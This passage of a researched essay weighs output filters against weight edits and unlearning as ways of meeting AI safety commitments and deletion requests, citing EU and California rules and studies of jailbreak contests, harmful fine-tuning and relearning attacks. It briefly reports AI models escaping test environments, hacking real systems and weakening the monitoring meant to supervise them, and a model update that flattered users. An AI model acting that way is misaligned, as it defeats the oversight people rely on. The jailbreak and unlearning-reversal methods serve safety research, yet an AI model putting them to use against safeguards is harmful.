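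The Code's safety and security chapter gives examples of acceptable mitigations, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring and filtering inputs or outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. The list contains both wrappers and changes to the weights, and the Code doesn't rank one above the other.

The commitment requires appropriate mitigations, which includes making them robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or further training, given how the company releases the model. An output filter could meet this requirement on a service that the company runs itself. It would be very hard to argue that the same filter meets it if the company published the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filter.

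The Code also provides for outside evaluators to get access to the version of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, so a company can't rely on a filter to hide the underlying capability from everyone who examines the model. This combination is sensible because the wrapper can count toward reducing the risk while evaluators can still find out what it suppresses.

### A third of the original computing power

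European guidance also addresses when someone has modified a model, though for a different reason. Companies often adapt models that others have built, and the European Commission had to decide when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties. Under its July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

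If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23.

Most wrappers fall far below this threshold. A word-list filter needs no training, and even GRUN, which is a trained module, needs very little. Meta reported that training the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 took about 1.46 million GPU-hours, so the threshold would be about 487,000. Ren and colleagues trained GRUN for that model in 0.02 GPU-hours, about 24 million times less than the threshold. The chips may have differed, but not by nearly that much.

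Under this test, a company that adds a wrapper to someone else's model therefore hasn't modified it, so the original provider keeps the duties that come with the model. That seems fair to a small firm that blocks one address in its customer-service chatbot, because the firm would otherwise take on a frontier developer's paperwork for making the chatbot safer.

But the test doesn't separate wrappers from changes to the weights. When Ren and colleagues updated all of the model's weights with the same forgetting objective, the training took 3.19 GPU-hours, which is still about 150,000 times below the threshold. Under the guideline, this would not count as a modification even if every weight changed. Nor would a short training run that removes a model's refusals, though it could make the model far more dangerous. Computing power is therefore a poor measure of a change in risk, although the Commission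 can respond that the threshold is only indicative and that the underlying question is whether the change is significant.

The original developer, by contrast, keeps its duties whether it adds a filter or trains the model further, because the guidelines treat its later work on a model as part of the same model's life cycle. The guidelines use the threshold for "modification" to determine who is responsible for a model, so a developer misuses it by citing it to argue that a wrapper or a light edit has left its model's risks unchanged.

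### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, builds on companies' own commitments. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews whether they are adequate before deploying the model or using it extensively in-house. The law doesn't prescribe particular mitigations, so a filter is acceptable if it is consistent with the company's framework.

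The wording of a promise therefore has legal consequences. If a framework commits the company to running classifiers on all public products, switching them off could be a violation even though the weights haven't changed. If it instead commits the company to releasing only models that lack a certain capability, adding a filter to a model that has that capability would not comply. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and a separate rule covers false statements.

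The law lets developers promise less, but they must publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days and give reasons. This makes it harder to weaken a safeguard quietly, but it does not set a minimum level of safety.

The document that contains the promise also matters. Anthropic notes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles the specific thresholds of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. A company could therefore fall short of its best-known safety policy without necessarily breaking the law.

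### Should the promise be about the system or the model?

The argument for accepting wrappers is the same as the earlier argument for judging only the deployed system. Instructions for a weapon hurt nobody until they reach someone who can use them, and a filter can block them at that point. Amodei writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. On this view, a safety promise should cover the deployed system, and asking for a change in the weights mistakes one means of preventing harm for the goal itself.

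A wrapper also lets a developer restrict knowledge selectively, which is useful for a safety commitment but not for a deletion request. A person who wants their address erased doesn't want anyone to have it, but society wants some people to know virology. A developer can lift a filter for one vetted laboratory and keep it in place for everyone else. Removing the knowledge from the weights would take it away from the laboratory too, probably along with some harmless biology.

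The opposing argument is that a model lasts longer than any one deployment. The developer may put the same weights into a new product, give staff a less restricted version, let customers train the model further, or publish the weights. A promise about the model would cover all of these, but a promise about today's chatbot would have to be made again each time.

OpenAI's rules support this objection. Its framework can require a new review when OpenAI lets customers train a model further or releases the model's weights, even if no weight has changed. Yet a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model that never reached the High level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, although its weights are different. Such changes usually don't overturn a finding that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but a finding that the safeguards are adequate holds only under the conditions in which OpenAI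 tested them.

But a promise about a model's capabilities can also stop being true. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and prompting methods may later get more out of the same weights. So a developer that says "our model can't do this" is also making a claim about future discoveries, which it may control less than its own filters.

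The argument from outputs has a more serious gap: it assumes that the wrapper's strength doesn't depend on the model inside. That is reasonable when the threat is a novice asking about viruses, but much less so when the model itself might attack the wrapper. OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass its sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to control every other risk. Johnson reports that models from several leading companies did escape their test environments during the summer of 2026, in some cases hacking into real systems while pursuing an objective. Amodei describes this danger differently from misuse. He writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

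For misuse by the public, it is better to assess the whole system than the model alone, and a good wrapper can fulfil a safety commitment as long as the developer controls every way of reaching the model. A wrapper alone is weak support for a commitment about loss of control, so the developer also needs evidence about the model's own capabilities and tendencies.

A developer can partly answer the objection about lasting promises by making a promise that covers future deployments, as Anthropic did when it agreed with music publishers to apply its guardrails to later models and products. A developer could promise that nobody will run a particular set of weights, in any product or internal tool, without safeguards of at least a stated strength. The promise would have to remain in force after the last product closes, because the developer may keep the weights. SB 53 already accounts for this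 by including the storage of a model, as well as its use, in its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU Code calls for companies to keep securing a model's weights until they publish or delete them.

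## How access to the weights decides what a wrapper protects

A promise never to run certain weights without safeguards is only as good as the developer's control over the weights file. The reason is a short argument:

1. A wrapper acts only on requests that pass through it.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without sending requests through the wrapper.
3. The wrapper's guarantee therefore covers one route to the model, and not the model itself.

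If someone copies the filtering developer's weights to another computer and asks for the address, the model writes "14 Elm Street". The filter still works, but the request never reaches it.

The first premise is nearly a definition. ChatGPT's name filter, for example, worked on the website but not in the API. The second premise needs two qualifications. Running a large model takes specialized chips, so most individuals can't do it, but a company or government that can rent the chips can. And if the developer has folded its steering vector into the bias, which isn't possible for gated wrappers, anyone who copies the file gets the edited version and would have to undo the edit to get the original model.

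Researchers who study open-weight models accept the second premise. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think filters can be very valuable to release alongside a model, but call them "trivial" to disable for anyone who has it. Turani and colleagues designed their gated rotation, GUARD-IT, for closed serving, and state that anyone with access to the weights can recover the original model. They recommend it as a complement to removal, not a replacement, if a developer publishes the weights. Their model closely matched one that never saw the forgotten authors, but this match therefore holds only for people who go through the service.

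Someone who holds the weights can also train them further and undo an edit, so access to the weights threatens every safeguard, not just wrappers. Casper and colleagues agree that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this burdensome. But reversing a change to the weights usually takes some data and training, while avoiding a wrapper takes neither. A change to the weights is also stored in the model file, so anyone who steals or downloads it starts from the changed model.

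### If nobody outside can reach the weights

Suppose a provider keeps the weights on its own computers and puts a wrapper that almost never fails on every interface. Outsiders then get nothing from the service that they wouldn't get from a retrained model, so for practical purposes the provider seems to have changed the model.

This argument is good but incomplete. A provider that keeps its weights private can also correct its mistakes. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month.

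The argument is weak because it requires that nobody outside ever get access to the weights for as long as the file exists. Suppose the file has a 2% chance of leaking each year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, over ten years. If the person who complained lives at 14 Elm Street for another 30 years, the chance over that time is about 45%. The 2% is made up, but a small yearly risk adds up when a secret stays sensitive for decades. There are at least six ways the file could end up being used without the wrapper.

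**Theft.** A thief who copies the weights file gets the model without the wrapper.

Some of the provider's engineers need to run the model without the wrapper, for example to test it for dangerous capabilities. The provider can limit and record this access but can't eliminate it. Software can have similar privileges. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them.

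Some providers let customers train a model further through an API. The customers never receive the weights file, but their training changes the weights. An output filter still checks each reply, but a steering vector is less dependable because the developer calculated it from the old model's activations, and the new model's may differ. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have shown models to be vulnerable to tampering through fine-tuning APIs, so the provider needs to retest its wrapper on each customer's version.

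**Later release.** A provider may later publish a model it has kept private. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on 23 October 2026 that the model was available through the company's apps and API, and that the full weights would follow by 4 November. A filter on Moonshot's own service would therefore have covered every outside user for less than two weeks. Casper and colleagues see a benefit in staged releases because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before it gives up control.

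A songwriter who suspects that a filter is hiding memorized lyrics might ask a court to let an expert examine the model without the filter. The court would probably require confidentiality, so the public would learn nothing, but someone outside the company would have had access to the weights. A court might also order a company to preserve a model it had planned to destroy.

When a model changes owners, a buyer or an administrator handling a bankruptcy may want the weights but not the old service. The seller's promises may bind the new owner, depending on the law and the contract, but the wrapper will work only if someone installs it. GUARD-IT, for example, keeps its vectors in a separate store, so a careless transfer could leave them behind.

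The reverse argument therefore supports a claim about what particular people can do at a particular time, such as "Members of the public cannot currently get this address from our service." Private weights and a reliable wrapper can support that claim as well as retraining can. The argument doesn't support a claim about what the company possesses, because the company can always access the weights.

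### Destroying the key

Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without a key. A company that needs to delete an encrypted backup sometimes destroys the key and leaves the scrambled file in place. People sometimes accept this as deletion because nobody, including the company, can read the file anymore. A typical 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and a computer trying a trillion a second would need more than 10^57 years to try them all. The method works only if the encryption is sound, no copy of the key survives, and nobody has a readable copy of the data.

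A wrapper doesn't do the same thing, though a developer might claim that it comes close because users can't get the address out of the weights. The developer still can, by running the model without the wrapper, so it has kept the equivalent of the key. It resembles a company that encrypts a customer's record, keeps the key and promises not to use it. The promise may be sincere, and might help to show that the data are "beyond use" in the British regulator's sense, but the company hasn't deleted the data.

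The developer can't easily destroy the equivalent of the key either. A company can encrypt each customer's record with a different key and destroy one key without affecting the other customers. The weights that encode the address also affect the model's other outputs, so no key could cover the address alone. If the developer encrypted the whole weights file and destroyed the key, it would lose the model too. The retraining developer has no further use for its old model, so it could encrypt the archived weights, destroy the key, and have a strong claim to have deleted them.

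A provider could try to give up its access to the weights while keeping the model in service. Some chips can store a file encrypted and decrypt it only for approved software. The provider could approve one program that includes the wrapper, then destroy its means of approving any other. This would come much closer to destroying a key, but the provider could never repair the wrapper if someone found a way around it. A provider that can freely update the wrapper can also replace it with one that does nothing.

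### OpenAI's worst-case tests

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on a filter, so it has to consider what the model could do without one and what others could train it to do. To study this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

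The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then played that attacker, using OpenAI's training methods. They trained one version of the model to comply with harmful requests, which reduced its refusal rate on them to nearly 0% without much loss of general ability. They gave other versions additional training, either in biology with a web browser or in hacking on 264 competition challenges.

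Examining only the released version would have been misleading, as one biology test shows. The test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the additional training it scored above the experts. The refusals came from ordinary safety training rather than a wrapper, though a filter would have produced the same score.

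Even so, the modified model was generally weaker than o3, a private OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High level of biological risk. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and did worse on the others. The two performed about equally on outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit. The additional training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Every model tested scored 0% in simulated computer networks unless it received hints.

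According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either area. OpenAI could therefore make a claim about the model's capabilities that didn't depend on a wrapper, and it had tested that claim under roughly the conditions an open release creates.

The promise covers only the capabilities the team managed to draw out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that better supporting software might have helped the model, and that an attacker could try training it on documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology data. To see whether this mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in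 this way. The two did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

### Moonshot cuts the hacking data

Moonshot instead removed material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that the published model would be worse at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company had noticed its models getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it expanded the later stages of training. It traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage that follows the initial pre-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

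It then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual defenses switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The scores come from Maier and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

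| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new training would have added to K3's score, or about a sixth. This comparison resembles the one with a retrained reference, because one version learned from the security material in the later stages and the other didn't. The released model has none of that material's influence, yet it still has most of the skill.

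There are two likely reasons. First, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts couldn't affect anything K3 had already learned. Second, finding flaws in programs draws on the same knowledge as writing and repairing them, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, because it isn't clear how well filtering can limit a harmful ability, such as attacking computer systems, when it is closely tied to a useful one, such as defending them.

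Moonshot's stated aim was to keep an open release from extending what AI can do in cyberattacks, which is more modest than making the model harmless. It argued that the model remained behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. On Moonshot's test, the cuts lowered the model's rank among open models, since the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's.

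Other tests are less reassuring. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a private model that Anthropic had released in June when both were tested on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. This result fits Moonshot's claim to be a few months behind the private models. It also means that, despite the cuts, the release made a more capable model available for anyone to download than any before it.

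Wallace and colleagues recognized a further weakness of a rule based on relative position when they compared gpt-oss with its competitors. Each release in a series can look like a small step beyond the last, but together the steps can reach a dangerous level. Developers also have to consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, and 81% is a high score for a model whose weights can't be withdrawn after release.

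### Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start

The most encouraging evidence comes from removing the data earlier and more thoroughly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered text for one model and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

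A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. In the stricter version of the filtering, the team removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents for the main stage of training. In the milder version, a trained classifier also read the flagged documents for the final stage and put back the ones it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

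The team measured the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, far above chance, so they first dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no measurable loss.

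They then simulated someone who downloads a model and tries to teach it the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this training. In the studies that O'Brien and colleagues review, safeguards that developers add by changing a finished model's weights typically fail within a few hundred steps. One such method, circuit breaking, quickly lost its effect even when the team trained the model further on harmless encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics didn't change under the same training.

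O'Brien and colleagues quote a possible explanation from earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that further training rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. They found that it usually adds a thin layer on top, which they also call a "wrapper", although this kind is part of the weights. If a model never learned the material, it has no hidden capability for later training to uncover.

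The experiment is limited because the models were small and the questions test factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. Filtering also can't prevent a model from using information it is given. The filtered models did well when the team put a paper's abstract containing the answer into the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defenses withstood further training and supplied information at the same time.

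The three cases suggest that the effect of removing data depends on how much a developer removes and when. OpenAI halved some of its biology data and saw little effect, Moonshot made cuts only in the later stages of training and saw a modest effect, and O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything from the beginning and saw a large one. But the models and subjects differ too much for this to be a controlled comparison. For example, hacking may be harder to isolate than facts about viruses.

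Some researchers are trying to make published weights resist learning new material. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied existing suppression methods to a small model that had never learned about 20 fictional authors, then trained it on facts about them. With one method, a score for how much of this material could be extracted rose from 0.032 to 0.257, so a low score at release gave little protection against later training. Their own method adjusts parts of the network so that training on the forbidden subject barely changes them, and it resisted better than the existing methods.

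Filtered training data could also help a provider that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and, for trusted users, connect it to a restricted database that holds that knowledge. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the weights hold the knowledge and a wrapper hides it. A thief who took only the weights would not get the virology that a vaccine laboratory could still look up. The provider would have to guard the database, but could delete an entry at any time.

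Leaving the data out of training works even better for a private address than for virology, because someone who downloads the retraining developer's model can't teach it that the person lives at 14 Elm Street without already knowing the address.

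## How robust wrappers and weight edits are

Most developers who change a model's weights train the finished model a little further so that it stops giving the answer, which costs much less than retraining it from scratch. Researchers have tested how robust both wrappers and these edits are, and found that many of the edits are easy to undo, even though an edit stays in the weights file and so seems more durable than a wrapper.

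### Hostile prompts

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters behind its commitment on chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a "constitution", and had a language model generate examples of each. They used the examples to train one classifier for questions and another for replies.

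About 183 people actively attacked a prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions over all their attempts. The prototype was too strict for a real product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

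A later version was much more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that the updated classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by the classifiers for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. After five days, four of them got answers to all eight of the test's questions, one with a universal jailbreak. They had some help that real attackers wouldn't get, because software told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the week.

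These tests also allow a comparison with Claude's ordinary safety training, which changes the weights. Without the classifiers, that training stopped only 14% of the 10,000 attacks. This comparison is a little unfair to safety training, because the set included many attacks already known to work on safety-trained models. A fairer one uses a sample of prompts from the first contest, written by people who were also trying to beat the classifiers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these prompts. Safety training lowered this to 14%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

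In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a successor whose first stage is a probe. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's own activations, which adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that reads the question and the reply together. The software then combines the two scores. The table compares this production version with three earlier designs. In the table, a serious weakness means an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five forbidden questions.

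| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, first row = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

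Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

The production version clearly uses less compute, but its gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of serious weaknesses are so small. If it were no more robust than the two-stage design without a probe, testers making 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, and would find one or none about 48% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts from outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the design without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

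Disguising a request to get past a filter can also make the answer less accurate. Two kinds of disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This helps somewhat with weapons requests, where a wrong detail can ruin the attempt, but a house number is short enough to come out correctly even when the request is clumsily disguised.

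Weight edits can also be vulnerable to hostile prompts. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that attackers could easily reverse every existing unlearning technique, in some cases with prompts alone.

### When one success is enough

A filter that stops nearly everything can still be weak against someone who keeps trying. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". Suppose a filter misses exactly 1% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it blocks all of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is

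1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating a question usually gets the same verdict, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. If the provider closes an account after 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success at a 1% miss rate drops to 18%, although the attacker can open another account.

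How much an attacker gains from getting past a filter once depends on what the filter protects. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs correct help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a task needs ten such answers and the steps are independent, the attacker gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. Someone looking for a person's home address needs only one answer, so a filter strong enough to keep a commitment not to help build weapons may be too weak to protect a private address.

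Wrappers also fail when nobody is attacking them. In Sharma and colleagues' first contest, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a much larger lapse, in which the classifiers were missing from exchanges with contractors for 11 months. A weight edit has the advantage that nobody needs to switch it on, though a company can still load the wrong file.

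Extra layers help catch what a filter misses. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude rate the safety of each conversation just after replying. At a setting with 1% false alarms, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so the published miss rates of the older layers don't account for everything that got past them.

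### Rewording and translation

Ordinary users can accidentally defeat a weight edit by rephrasing a question or asking it in another language. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) cites several studies in which such questions brought out information that a model had supposedly unlearned.

Sondej and Yang show why this happens. They calculated how a small Llama model's weights would change if it unlearned the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". This change overlapped 54% with the change for unlearning the same fact in German, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and only 4% in Portuguese. It overlapped 84% with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". So the edit would do more damage to a different fact in English than to the same fact in any of the other four languages.

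A filter that searches for "14 Elm Street" handles translation just as badly. Filters that compare meanings do better, and rewording barely affected the one built by Pan and Wang. Sharma and colleagues included paraphrases and translations in their training examples so that their filter would catch reworded and translated text. A developer who finds that a filter is weak in Portuguese can retrain it without changing the main model, whereas another round of weight editing risks more damage to the model's general knowledge.

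### Compression

Companies often shrink a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that this can restore knowledge a model had supposedly unlearned. Yoon and colleagues, who want to reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a retrained model, cite the result as a sign that the training data's influence remained.

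Rounding can undo an edit. Suppose a weight was 0.52 in the original model and the edit moved it to 0.54. If the company rounds every weight to one decimal place, both values become 0.5, and that part of the edit disappears. A bigger edit, to 0.58, would round to 0.6 and survive. But developers try to keep edits small to avoid harming the rest of the model, which makes rounding more likely to erase them.

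An output filter works on finished text, so compressing the model doesn't weaken the filter. Steering vectors and probes depend on the model's activations, which compression alters slightly, so the developer has to test them again. Someone who downloads an edited model and compresses it may undo the edit without knowing the model had been edited.

### Further training

Customers often train a model on their own documents without trying to recover anything it has forgotten. Earlier researchers had noticed that this harmless training can still bring back forgotten material, and they mostly attributed the effect to overlap in subject matter. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that the form of the sentences mattered more.

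They took a Llama 2 model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors and edited its weights so that it forgot ten of them. Then they tried to recover those authors' full names with two kinds of further training:

- One set of questions was about the forgotten authors but never asked for their names. It asked where they were born, for example.
- The other set asked for full names, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions, but only about authors the model was supposed to remember.

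Training on the second set consistently recovered more, even though that set didn't mention the forgotten authors. With one editing method, after 50 steps of unlearning, training on the first set recovered nothing however long it continued, while training on the second recovered names after a few updates. With another method, training on the second set recovered all the forgotten names. When the researchers repeated an earlier experiment on Harry Potter with equal amounts of training on each kind of text, meaningless filler restored the material about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

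In the running example, a delivery company that trains an edited model on "The home address of" followed by thousands of its customers' names could accidentally restore "14 Elm Street". Yoon, Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by rewriting the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning it, which also made the unlearning faster and less harmful to the model.

Deliberate retraining is a harsher test. Researchers commonly make a model unlearn a set of facts, then train it on 80% of them and ask about the other 20%. They choose the two groups to share as little information as possible. If the model again answers questions about the 20% correctly, the answers can hardly have come from the new training, so they must have still been in the weights.

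Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied this test to RMU, the weight-editing method that had beaten a filter on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on cybersecurity from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to guessing. The attack raised it to 54.6%, reversing about 90% of the drop. They also cite earlier tests in which models treated with leading methods recovered more than 88% of the knowledge.

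An output filter on the provider's own service is more robust here, because it can still block the address after a customer's training has led the model to produce it again.

### What edited models still contain

If a little training can restore a fact, the edit probably left intact most of what the model used to recall it. Several teams have checked this by examining the internals of edited models, mostly image classifiers, which take little enough compute to retrain for comparison.

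In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) made classifiers forget 100 classes from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million pictures. The edited models came close to a model retrained from scratch in accuracy, but every edited model's activations were more like the original's than the retrained model's. Some of this similarity is expected, since an edited model starts from the original's weights. But Kim and colleagues found that some methods had done little more than adjust the final layer, which names the class, while others had damaged the model's features in general.

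Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to switch forgotten classes back on. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates activations into a long list of features of which only a few are active at once, to find the features that indicate a class such as "bird". When an edited model looked at a bird, they changed each of those features to

u + 10 (o − u)

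where u is the feature's value in the edited model and o is its value in the original. If a feature was 1 in the original and 0 after the edit, it became 10. The edited model's remaining layers then finished the calculation.

Jang and colleagues tested 12 methods on two sets of pictures. With eight of the methods, accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 80% on both sets in at least one of the three layers tested. With one widely used method, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. They conclude that most methods only suppress information, and that outsiders can't detect this from a model's answers.

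That conclusion is probably right, but the test is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the eight methods was retraining, whose score on birds rose from 0% to 99.6%. Jang and colleagues explain that their retrained model started from a version already trained on a much larger collection of pictures, so it had never been free of birds. The test also amplifies a bird signal taken from the original model. A high score shows that the edited model's later layers can still use such a signal, but not whether its earlier layers still produce one. A method that resets whole layers scored 0% throughout, but its later layers may have become unable to use a signal that is still there.

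Two models can agree on every answer and still differ inside. For example, two tiny models might each multiply one feature by one final weight. In the first, the feature is 1 and the weight is 2. In the second, the feature is 2 and the weight is 1. Both output 2. Suppose one training step changes only the final weight, raising it by 0.1 times the feature. The first model's weight becomes 2.1 and its output 2.1, while the second's weight becomes 1.2 and its output 2.4. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove a general version of this in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, so a model that perfectly matches a retrained one when tested may stop matching it after the next update.

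They also compared eight editing methods after deleting 20% of a classifier's training pictures. To test how useful each model's features were for a new task, they trained a new final layer to recognize flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% for the retrained model, 89.7% for the unedited original, and between 75.5% and 89.7% for the edited models. On this measure, a wrapper around the original would have come closer to retraining than most edits.

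Dolgova and colleagues give a mathematical example of why it is hard to match a model retrained without the deleted data. If a model can rely on an easy shortcut, it may never learn a subtler pattern. Deleting even a tiny share of the data can make the subtler pattern more useful, so that a retrained model learns it and barely uses the shortcut. To match the retrained model, an edit would have to teach the original model the subtler pattern, which neither a filter nor an edit that only erases can do.

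Language models are harder to examine, but Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. They start with a wrapper that weakens a direction in the activations linked to a particular person, then train an adapter to imitate the resulting refusals so that they can remove the wrapper. They count the result as true erasure if the model rarely names the person and gives the name little probability early in its reply. Of nine models, four passed, three rarely named the person but still gave the name noticeable probability, and two named the person too often. Even for the models that passed, the test only measures outputs, and the original weights are still there underneath the adapter.

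### Edits that last longer

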